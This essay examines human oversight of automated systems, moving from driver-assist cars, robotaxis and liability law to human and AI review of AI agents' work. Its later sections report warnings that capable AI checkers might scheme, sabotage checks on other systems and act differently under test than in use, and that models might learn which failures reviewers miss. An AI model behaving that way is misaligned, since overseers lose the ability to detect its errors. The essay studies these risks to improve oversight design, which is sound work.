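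A taxi company has to pay its drivers, unlike a private owner who drives their own car. If a driver costs $20 an hour and the taxi covers 15 paid miles an hour, the driver adds about $1.33 to the cost of each mile. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If each cost $50,000, a made-up figure, they would add about 19 cents a mile. An AI backstop that prevented all of those crashes would save only about a seventh of what the driver costs. The average crash would have to cost about $350,000 for a perfect backstop to save as much as the driver costs.

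A better backstop therefore can't save the paid driver's job. Saving it would take passengers who pay extra for a human driver, or a law that stops competitors from operating without one. Some places also have no paid driver to protect. The Turkish report suggests that Level 4 vehicles could make up for a shortage of drivers in regions that are losing population, where the alternative may be no bus service.

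Private cars are also under pressure, but from their owners. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour spends 333 hours at the wheel. If they would pay $5 to free up each of those hours, a car that needed no attention would be worth nearly $1,700 a year to them. A Level 2++ car gives them little of that benefit because they must keep watching the road.

Toyota has more than one reason to keep the driver in private cars anyway. Okuchi cited cost. Akihiro Sarada, who heads Toyota's software development centre, cited safety and explainability for the Level 2++ label. MotorBox, not Toyota, suggests a legal reason, which is that the label lets Toyota put advanced software in millions of cars without taking on the legal burdens of real autonomy. Geography probably matters as well, because a taxi company can keep its cars to streets where the software works, while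 a private owner expects to drive anywhere. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI.

### Who pays for the crash

Under UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, drivers of cars like Toyota's in Europe must monitor the road at all times and remain responsible, and carmakers must make this clear in their advertising and at dealerships. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on those terms in April 2026, after 18 months of testing, according to TNW's *Toyota’s FSD-like system arrives in 2028, but the driver stays liable*.

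Such a rule can favour keeping the driver even where a driverless car would be much safer. Suppose a carmaker sold a million driverless cars, each covering 10,000 miles a year with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. They would have 6,700 injury crashes a year. If each crash cost $50,000 and the carmaker had to pay for all of them, it would owe $335 million, or $335 per car. Over the same distance, human drivers would have 37,700 injury crashes, costing nearly $1.9 billion, but the drivers and their insurers would pay. Removing the drivers would save about $1.55 billion overall but leave the carmaker $335 million worse off.

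The carmaker could recover its liability costs by charging each owner $335 a year, which owners would willingly pay because they would no longer need $1,885 of insurance. Liability therefore delays driverless private cars more than it rules them out, at least while crashes are frequent enough to predict. A carmaker would find it much harder to price the risk of a fault that affected every car on the same day.

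In the European Union, the carmaker's protection is also weakening. From 9 December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whatever SAE level the carmaker advertises. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove, and they can order companies to disclose evidence. TNW suggests that Toyota's guardrail may then be worth more than the Level 2++ label, because rules that engineers wrote down are easier to explain in court than the output of a neural network.

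The directive gives a rough way to test the legal explanation. If liability is the main reason for Level 2++, the label should lose much of its appeal in Europe, and carmakers there should start to accept responsibility for the driving. Mercedes already sells a Level 3 system, which drives the car while engaged. If Toyota keeps the driver in charge even where the label saves it little, cost or technical limits are the better explanation.

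Insurance would not push private drivers out either. With a backstop that prevented half of all injury crashes, a human driver in this example would cost about $940 a year to insure, about $600 more than a driverless car. Many people spend more than that on a hobby. But the figure is an average, and insurers would charge careless drivers far more, which might force some of them to stop driving.

### Software, where no licence protects the person

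In most software companies, no law requires a person to write or read the code. Competition is therefore less constrained than it is on the roads, and the person's share of the work has shrunk quickly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company where employees came to review a smaller share of code changes, but probably more changes in total. If output doubled, as managers had asked, employees reviewed about 50% more changes than before, while the number that no employee had read rose almost sixfold.

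In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. This is a better measure of control than Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, which doesn't show who decided what to build. The direction of change is more believable than the exact share, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and sells the product it was rating.

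People still matter in long tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene. If those interventions really were necessary, agents working alone would have finished fewer than half of those tasks. This figure also comes from the developer, but it is less flattering than the others, which makes it easier to believe.

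Programmers thus keep a role mainly because the agents still fail without them, and that reason weakens as the models improve. The law gives a Level 2++ driver a more secure role, because the duty to watch the road remains even when the software improves. But that duty is to supervise, so neither the programmer nor the driver can count on continuing to do the task.

### Requiring a person to do the task, or only to watch

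Few laws require a person to perform a task that a machine could do. A 2025 Illinois law does so for psychotherapy, in effect requiring a human-primary design. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client.

Far more laws require a person to be present or to supervise. American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, who use the autopilot for most of the flight. The rule has protected pilots' jobs, but the Asiana crash suggested that it has not kept them in practice at flying by hand.

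Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human supervision of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it does not require a person to do the work. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. An employer could have an AI rank every applicant and appoint one member of staff to oversee it. The article comes closest to requiring human judgement for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

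These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

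Paying a person to supervise a machine costs a company much less than paying a person to do the job, and the cost of supervision falls as the machine improves. In the taxi example, a driver in every car adds $1.33 a mile, but one remote supervisor for 20 cars adds less than 7 cents. A law that only required supervision would barely slow the change to driverless taxis, and it might not secure much supervision either. A clerk who has to oversee 1,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and unless the law limits the number, a competitor can ask its clerk to oversee 2,000.

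Governments have also been changing the law to allow vehicles without a human driver. Germany passed a law allowing Level 4 vehicles in 2021, and Japan has allowed them since 2023. Japan's government wants 10,000 buses, taxis and other Level 4 vehicles on the road by fiscal 2030, according to Clubic, and plans a certification scheme for Level 2++ cars. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, and vetoed a similar one in 2024. Under both bills, that person would only have had to sit in the cab and monitor the software.

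Public anger can take effect faster than legislation. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so the outcry and the regulator's response removed one company from the market without restoring human drivers.

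### What would show that a rule can hold

A rule that keeps people in charge is seriously tested only when a better and cheaper machine is available and nearby competitors are allowed to use it. The two-pilot rule has not been tested this way because no airline can yet buy a large passenger jet that regulators have approved to fly without pilots.

Illinois may provide a fairer test, because anyone there can talk about their troubles with a general-purpose chatbot. If in five years its residents still see licensed therapists noticeably more often than people in comparable states without such a law, the law will have kept people in charge of the task. If they use chatbots as much as people in those states do, it will have protected the profession's title while the work moved to chatbots. Researchers would also need figures from before the law, since states already differ in how many people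 see a therapist.

Taxis would provide a clearer test, because an inspector can see whether a car has a driver. Suppose one city required drivers and a similar city nearby did not, and the driverless taxis were cheaper and had fewer crashes. The strongest evidence that regulation can preserve human control would be if the first city kept its rule through several elections without its taxi trade collapsing. If it repealed the rule as soon as the price difference became obvious, that would suggest human control is a passing stage.

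An auditor could test a supervision rule by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the overseer caught. Counting the overseers wouldn't be enough, since the clerk with 29 seconds per decision would pass. If overseers caught 80 of every 100 planted errors in the first year and 20 in the fifth, the supervision would have failed even though the company still employed them. The auditor would have to keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, because people search more carefully when they expect to find something. For Article 14, regulators could start such audits in December 2027, when the first of its duties takes effect.

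## What this means for overseeing advanced AI

Planted errors can show whether an overseer is paying attention, but the overseer must also be able to recognise errors. That gets harder once the AI is better at the work than the overseer is.

Both arrangements for cars also exist in AI oversight. In human-primary oversight, people decide and act while an AI checks them. For example, an engineer changes a payment system, and an AI flags a line that would charge some customers twice. In machine-primary oversight, an AI agent makes the change while the engineer approves its requests or watches a log of its actions. Companies still let most such agents run only briefly without a person stepping in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

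Judging the agent's work is also a task, and either a person or an AI can be in charge of it. A person can rate the work while an AI points out possible faults, or an AI can rate it while people look only at the doubtful cases. A company could therefore hand its programming to agents and still keep people in charge of judging the results. Research on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge alone, is mostly about the task of judging.

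### Where the comparison with cars holds and where it breaks

An engineer who approves an agent's requests has much the same job as a Level 2 driver, watching software that usually gets things right. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. The limits of a backstop also apply to overseeing agents, since an AI that only catches errors can't supply a better plan.

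The comparison with a car's backstop breaks down because most office work has no aim as simple as preventing a collision. Engineers can write that aim down, test it with a dummy on a track, and agree afterwards on whether the car hit anything. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a piece of analysis can mislead even if every statement in it is true, by leaving out relevant evidence or giving too much weight to a minor point. An AI that checks such work has to judge for itself what counts as a mistake.

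An AI backstop can be wrong to block a human's decision, however capable the AI is. Suppose a health official decides to keep a small rural clinic open, and the AI blocks the decision because the money would save more lives in a city hospital. The AI may be right about the lives saved, but it has also settled a question about fairness to rural patients that the official should have decided. A more capable AI would estimate the lives saved more accurately and block the decision with more confidence.

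A car's braking software doesn't fail on purpose, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, that more capable AI systems might learn to scheme and to sabotage the checking of other systems. Ordinary testing works for faults that occur by chance. If a checker catches 990 of 1,000 planted errors, it will probably catch about 99 per cent of similar errors in use. But a checker that could tell a test from real use might catch all 1,000 and then, in use, let through the one error it had a reason to hide. Someone therefore has to check an advanced backstop's aims as well as its accuracy, which is a large part of the problem the backstop was meant to solve.

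These differences are a reason to limit what an AI backstop may do on its own. Engineers can let it override a person under conditions that the engineers can state in advance, such as a payment above a set limit or a command that would erase the only backup. Elsewhere it can flag a problem and leave the decision to the person. If it flags something that isn't a mistake, the person loses only a few minutes.

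### When the worker and the checker make the same mistakes

A human-primary design loses much of its protection if the same model both advises the person and checks the result. An engineer might ask a model how to store passwords, follow its advice, and then ask it to review the code. If the advice was bad, the model is likely to miss the problem in its review for the same reason.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this problem in code review. Without an outside specification of what the code should do, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. If the reviewer and the agent that wrote the code come from the same family of models, they also share training data and blind spots.

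The harm depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Suppose an agent gets a share p of yes-or-no questions wrong, and its checker would get the same share wrong. The chance that both are wrong on a question is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their errors. If p is 10 per cent and the errors are unrelated (r = 0), both are wrong on 1 question in 100, so the checker catches 90 per cent of the agent's mistakes. At r = 0.2, both are wrong on 2.8 questions in 100. At r = 0.77, both are wrong on 7.9, and the checker catches only about a fifth of the mistakes.

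*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is the source of the 0.77 figure, which is the average correlation between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The formula only illustrates what such a correlation could mean, because forecasting errors are a matter of degree and some of the overlap comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. One of the models, GPT-4o, is also old.

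Newer models' mistakes may overlap even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. An AI checker may therefore get better at the task while becoming less useful as an independent check on another AI.

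People can catch mistakes that two similar models would both miss, which is a reason to involve them even if they are worse at the task. As with doctors and diagnostic AI, though, someone has to be able to tell when the person is right.

### How well people judge stronger systems

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the aim of amplified oversight with the example of a person judging a move by AlphaGo. Ideally, the person would judge the move as well as if they understood all the reasons behind it and had unlimited time to reflect. The paper proposes having AI systems help find those reasons, and reducing a question that is too hard for people to ones they can probably judge.

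Any such method has to do better than accepting whatever the AI says. In both experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right about 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after questioning the model, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

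In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That group was right 73 per cent of the time, and the other group 74 per cent. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong.

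In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that people's own knowledge probably explained part of the gain. Participants could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

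Jain and colleagues had more success by dividing the work between people and an AI. Both judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI rater that searched the web judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, and individual people 75.1 per cent. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so the researchers gave people only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On those sentences, the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time, against 60.5 per cent for the AI. Using the human verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

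The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. Search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, worked best. They raised accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

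This is some of the best evidence that people can improve on a better AI, but they judged only the 15 per cent of sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its confident mistakes never reached them. When people rated everything, they did not beat the AI alone, even with its help. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be exaggerated. Some raters had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the final improvement.

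Another method, debate, has two copies of a strong AI argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Its supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend against an able opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 on ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking to a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time, left accuracy at about 50 per cent.

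When the researchers combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Having people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

But guessing would score 50 per cent on these two-choice questions. GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges, was right about 85 per cent of the time before reading any debate and 90 per cent afterwards. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers deliberately included many with false beliefs. Still, a person helped by debate can remain much less accurate than a machine that decides alone. Debate did not reliably help AI judges either. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent after debate, though the drop could be due to chance.

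Outside experiments, a person usually reviews one model's answer with no opponent to challenge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to the single-adviser condition, in which judges have been less accurate than in debates. A real adviser, though, would usually be right far more than half the time. The gap in strength between judge and AI also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 research on four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. For the same gap in strength, debate worked better than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

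### Whether a judge has to be able to do the work

Checking work can take much less skill than doing it. A taxi passenger who can't drive can still tell whether the car has reached the right address. The quoted evidence in Jain and colleagues' experiment helped similarly, because a rater doesn't have to be an expert to see that a reliable source contradicts a sentence.

Relins and Birks argue that much of the work public services want to give to AI isn't like this. Older AI tools in policing produced a score or a possible match, and an officer added context the tool didn't have. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis the officer would have written. To find a mistake in its summary of a long case file, the officer has to already know the file or read it, and then no longer needs the summary. Relins and Birks therefore call human review of such work "incoherent", because thorough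 checking takes the time the AI was meant to save.

Their paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and it has not yet been peer-reviewed. It is persuasive about checking every summary in full, but other checks take less work. A model can give the page number for each statement, which makes false statements easy to catch, though not omissions. A supervisor can also check a sample. If 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, fully checking 100 of them will find about five, which is enough for a rough estimate of how reliable the tool is. But about 45 faulty summaries would remain in use, so sampling does little for the people whose files they describe.

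A human-primary design avoids the objection. If the officer reads the file and writes the summary, an AI can then flag a witness statement the summary leaves out. The officer already knows the case and can judge the flag in a minute. But the design saves almost no time, so it makes sense mainly where a missed fact would do more harm than the extra hours.

People who have the skill to check may still do it badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output and believed these checks were sufficient, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A better interface may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy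 did not meaningfully improve.

A judge therefore needs to know what evidence would show that the work was wrong, but doesn't always need to be able to do it. These studies may not predict how well an engineer oversees a familiar system over several months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

### Oversight that weakens the overseer

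Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's argument that people lose the skill to step in when they no longer do the work, and add a feedback loop through training. Companies train models partly on human approval, and tired reviewers tend to approve plans that read smoothly. The model therefore learns to write smoother plans, which reviewers examine even less closely. This can happen without any developer intending it. A model might also learn which failures reviewers tend to miss.

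Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. They disagree, too, with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. These would help, they say, but explanations can be wrong, can make people trust an agent too much, and do nothing about the tiredness that comes from long sessions.

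The most optimistic objection is that people will have less to oversee as developers get better at aligning AI with human wishes. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers rely on human ratings to align AI, so careless ratings would produce models that encourage careless oversight. This is their strongest reply because it would hold even if reviewers lost none of their skill. Developers could partly protect against careless ratings by checking approvals against an independent measure of the work's quality.

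The claim about lost skill is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and the colonoscopy studies gave conflicting results on whether doctors' unaided performance fell. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters' unaided performance rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent between the first and last rounds. Weaker raters may have dropped out, but the result suggests that people can get better at judging AI output through practice. These raters had to research each sentence and reach a verdict, which is much better practice than approving a request with one click. Reviewers would get more of this practice if they recorded their own view before seeing the agent's, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

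However, the raters needed different help as they improved. In the last round, the quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate than working alone. A design that helps new overseers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

The Straits Times column describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the person overseeing a system absorbs the blame for its failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. It also warns that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no human control. This may be partly because a company that believes someone is checking has less incentive to build other safeguards.

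### Which decisions people should keep

Like the clerk with 29 seconds for each decision, an engineer who has to approve hundreds of requests a day can't examine any of them closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting out in advance what an agent may do without asking, using software to check anything that doesn't require judgement, and requiring approval before consequential steps. This gives people more time for the decisions that most need human judgement.

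Those are decisions that nobody can reverse, and decisions that depend on what people value. A veto is worth more when a mistake would do more harm, as the earlier calculations showed. On questions of value, Jain and colleagues note that humans are by definition more accurate about human preferences than an AI is. Such preferences change, and an AI that predicts them well in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. But people can only exercise this authority if they have time to think:

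| Kind of decision | Example | Who should decide | What the other party does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible or value-laden, with time to think | Closing a rural clinic | A person | The AI flags omissions and risks |
| Reversible, with results that are easy to check | Fixing a fault in a test version of a program | The AI | People check results and a sample of the work |
| Reversible, with results that are hard to check | Judging whether a sentence is accurate | The AI where it has proved reliable, and a person elsewhere | The AI supplies evidence without a verdict |
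| Irreversible and too fast for a person | Cutting power to one district to stop a wider blackout | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | People review each case and adjust the limits |

Designers can sometimes move a decision from one row to another. If a bank holds every large transfer for an hour, a person can stop a payment that would otherwise have been irreversible within seconds. Where a delay isn't possible, a person asked to approve each action would only appear to be in control.

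Relins and Birks object that an organisation can't easily tell in advance which decisions have high stakes. A routine summary of an incident becomes important when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether someone is in danger. The rule should therefore apply to the action someone takes, whatever tool produced the information. The supervisor would then have to read the original report before deciding, even if the force had classed the summary as routine.

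They recommend stronger measures for policing, including pausing operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks, and preferring narrow tools where those would do. A pause is reasonable for decisions that affect a person's liberty. It is harder to defend where officers lack the time to read reports at all, because an imperfect AI summary might be better than nothing. That would need to be tested against what the force manages without AI.

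### What to measure

An organisation that keeps a person in the process should compare the joint results of the person and the AI with those of the AI alone, not only with those of the person alone.

An evaluation of human oversight should measure the reviewer's accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets wrong. A reviewer who approves everything from an AI that is 99 per cent accurate will be right 99 per cent of the time and catch no mistakes. The share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer catches, and the share of its good work that the reviewer rejects, show whether the review helps. Estimating the share of mistakes caught to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 mistakes. An agent that is wrong once in 100 tasks would take about 10,000 tasks to make that many, so planted errors become more necessary as agents improve.

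AI systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 1,000 cases a day, the first system would need 96 more reviews a day.

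The coding study with 36 participants found that reviewers' confidence and activity are poor substitutes for these measurements. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often people reject an agent's work. If both fall, reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have improved. Planted errors can help distinguish the two explanations, because an attentive reviewer should still catch them.

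If an AI checks the agent's work, the organisation should also test whether the checker misses the errors the agent makes, and if so, try one from another developer. People who may have to take over need regular tests without the AI.

If reviewers catch few errors even with enough time, training and good evidence, their approval adds delay without much protection. The organisation should then either return the task to people, with the AI checking their work, or remove the approval step and say openly that people don't review individual actions. If it removes the step, it will have to rely on spending limits, delays and ways to undo the AI's work, and should not give the AI decisions for which those protections are too weak.
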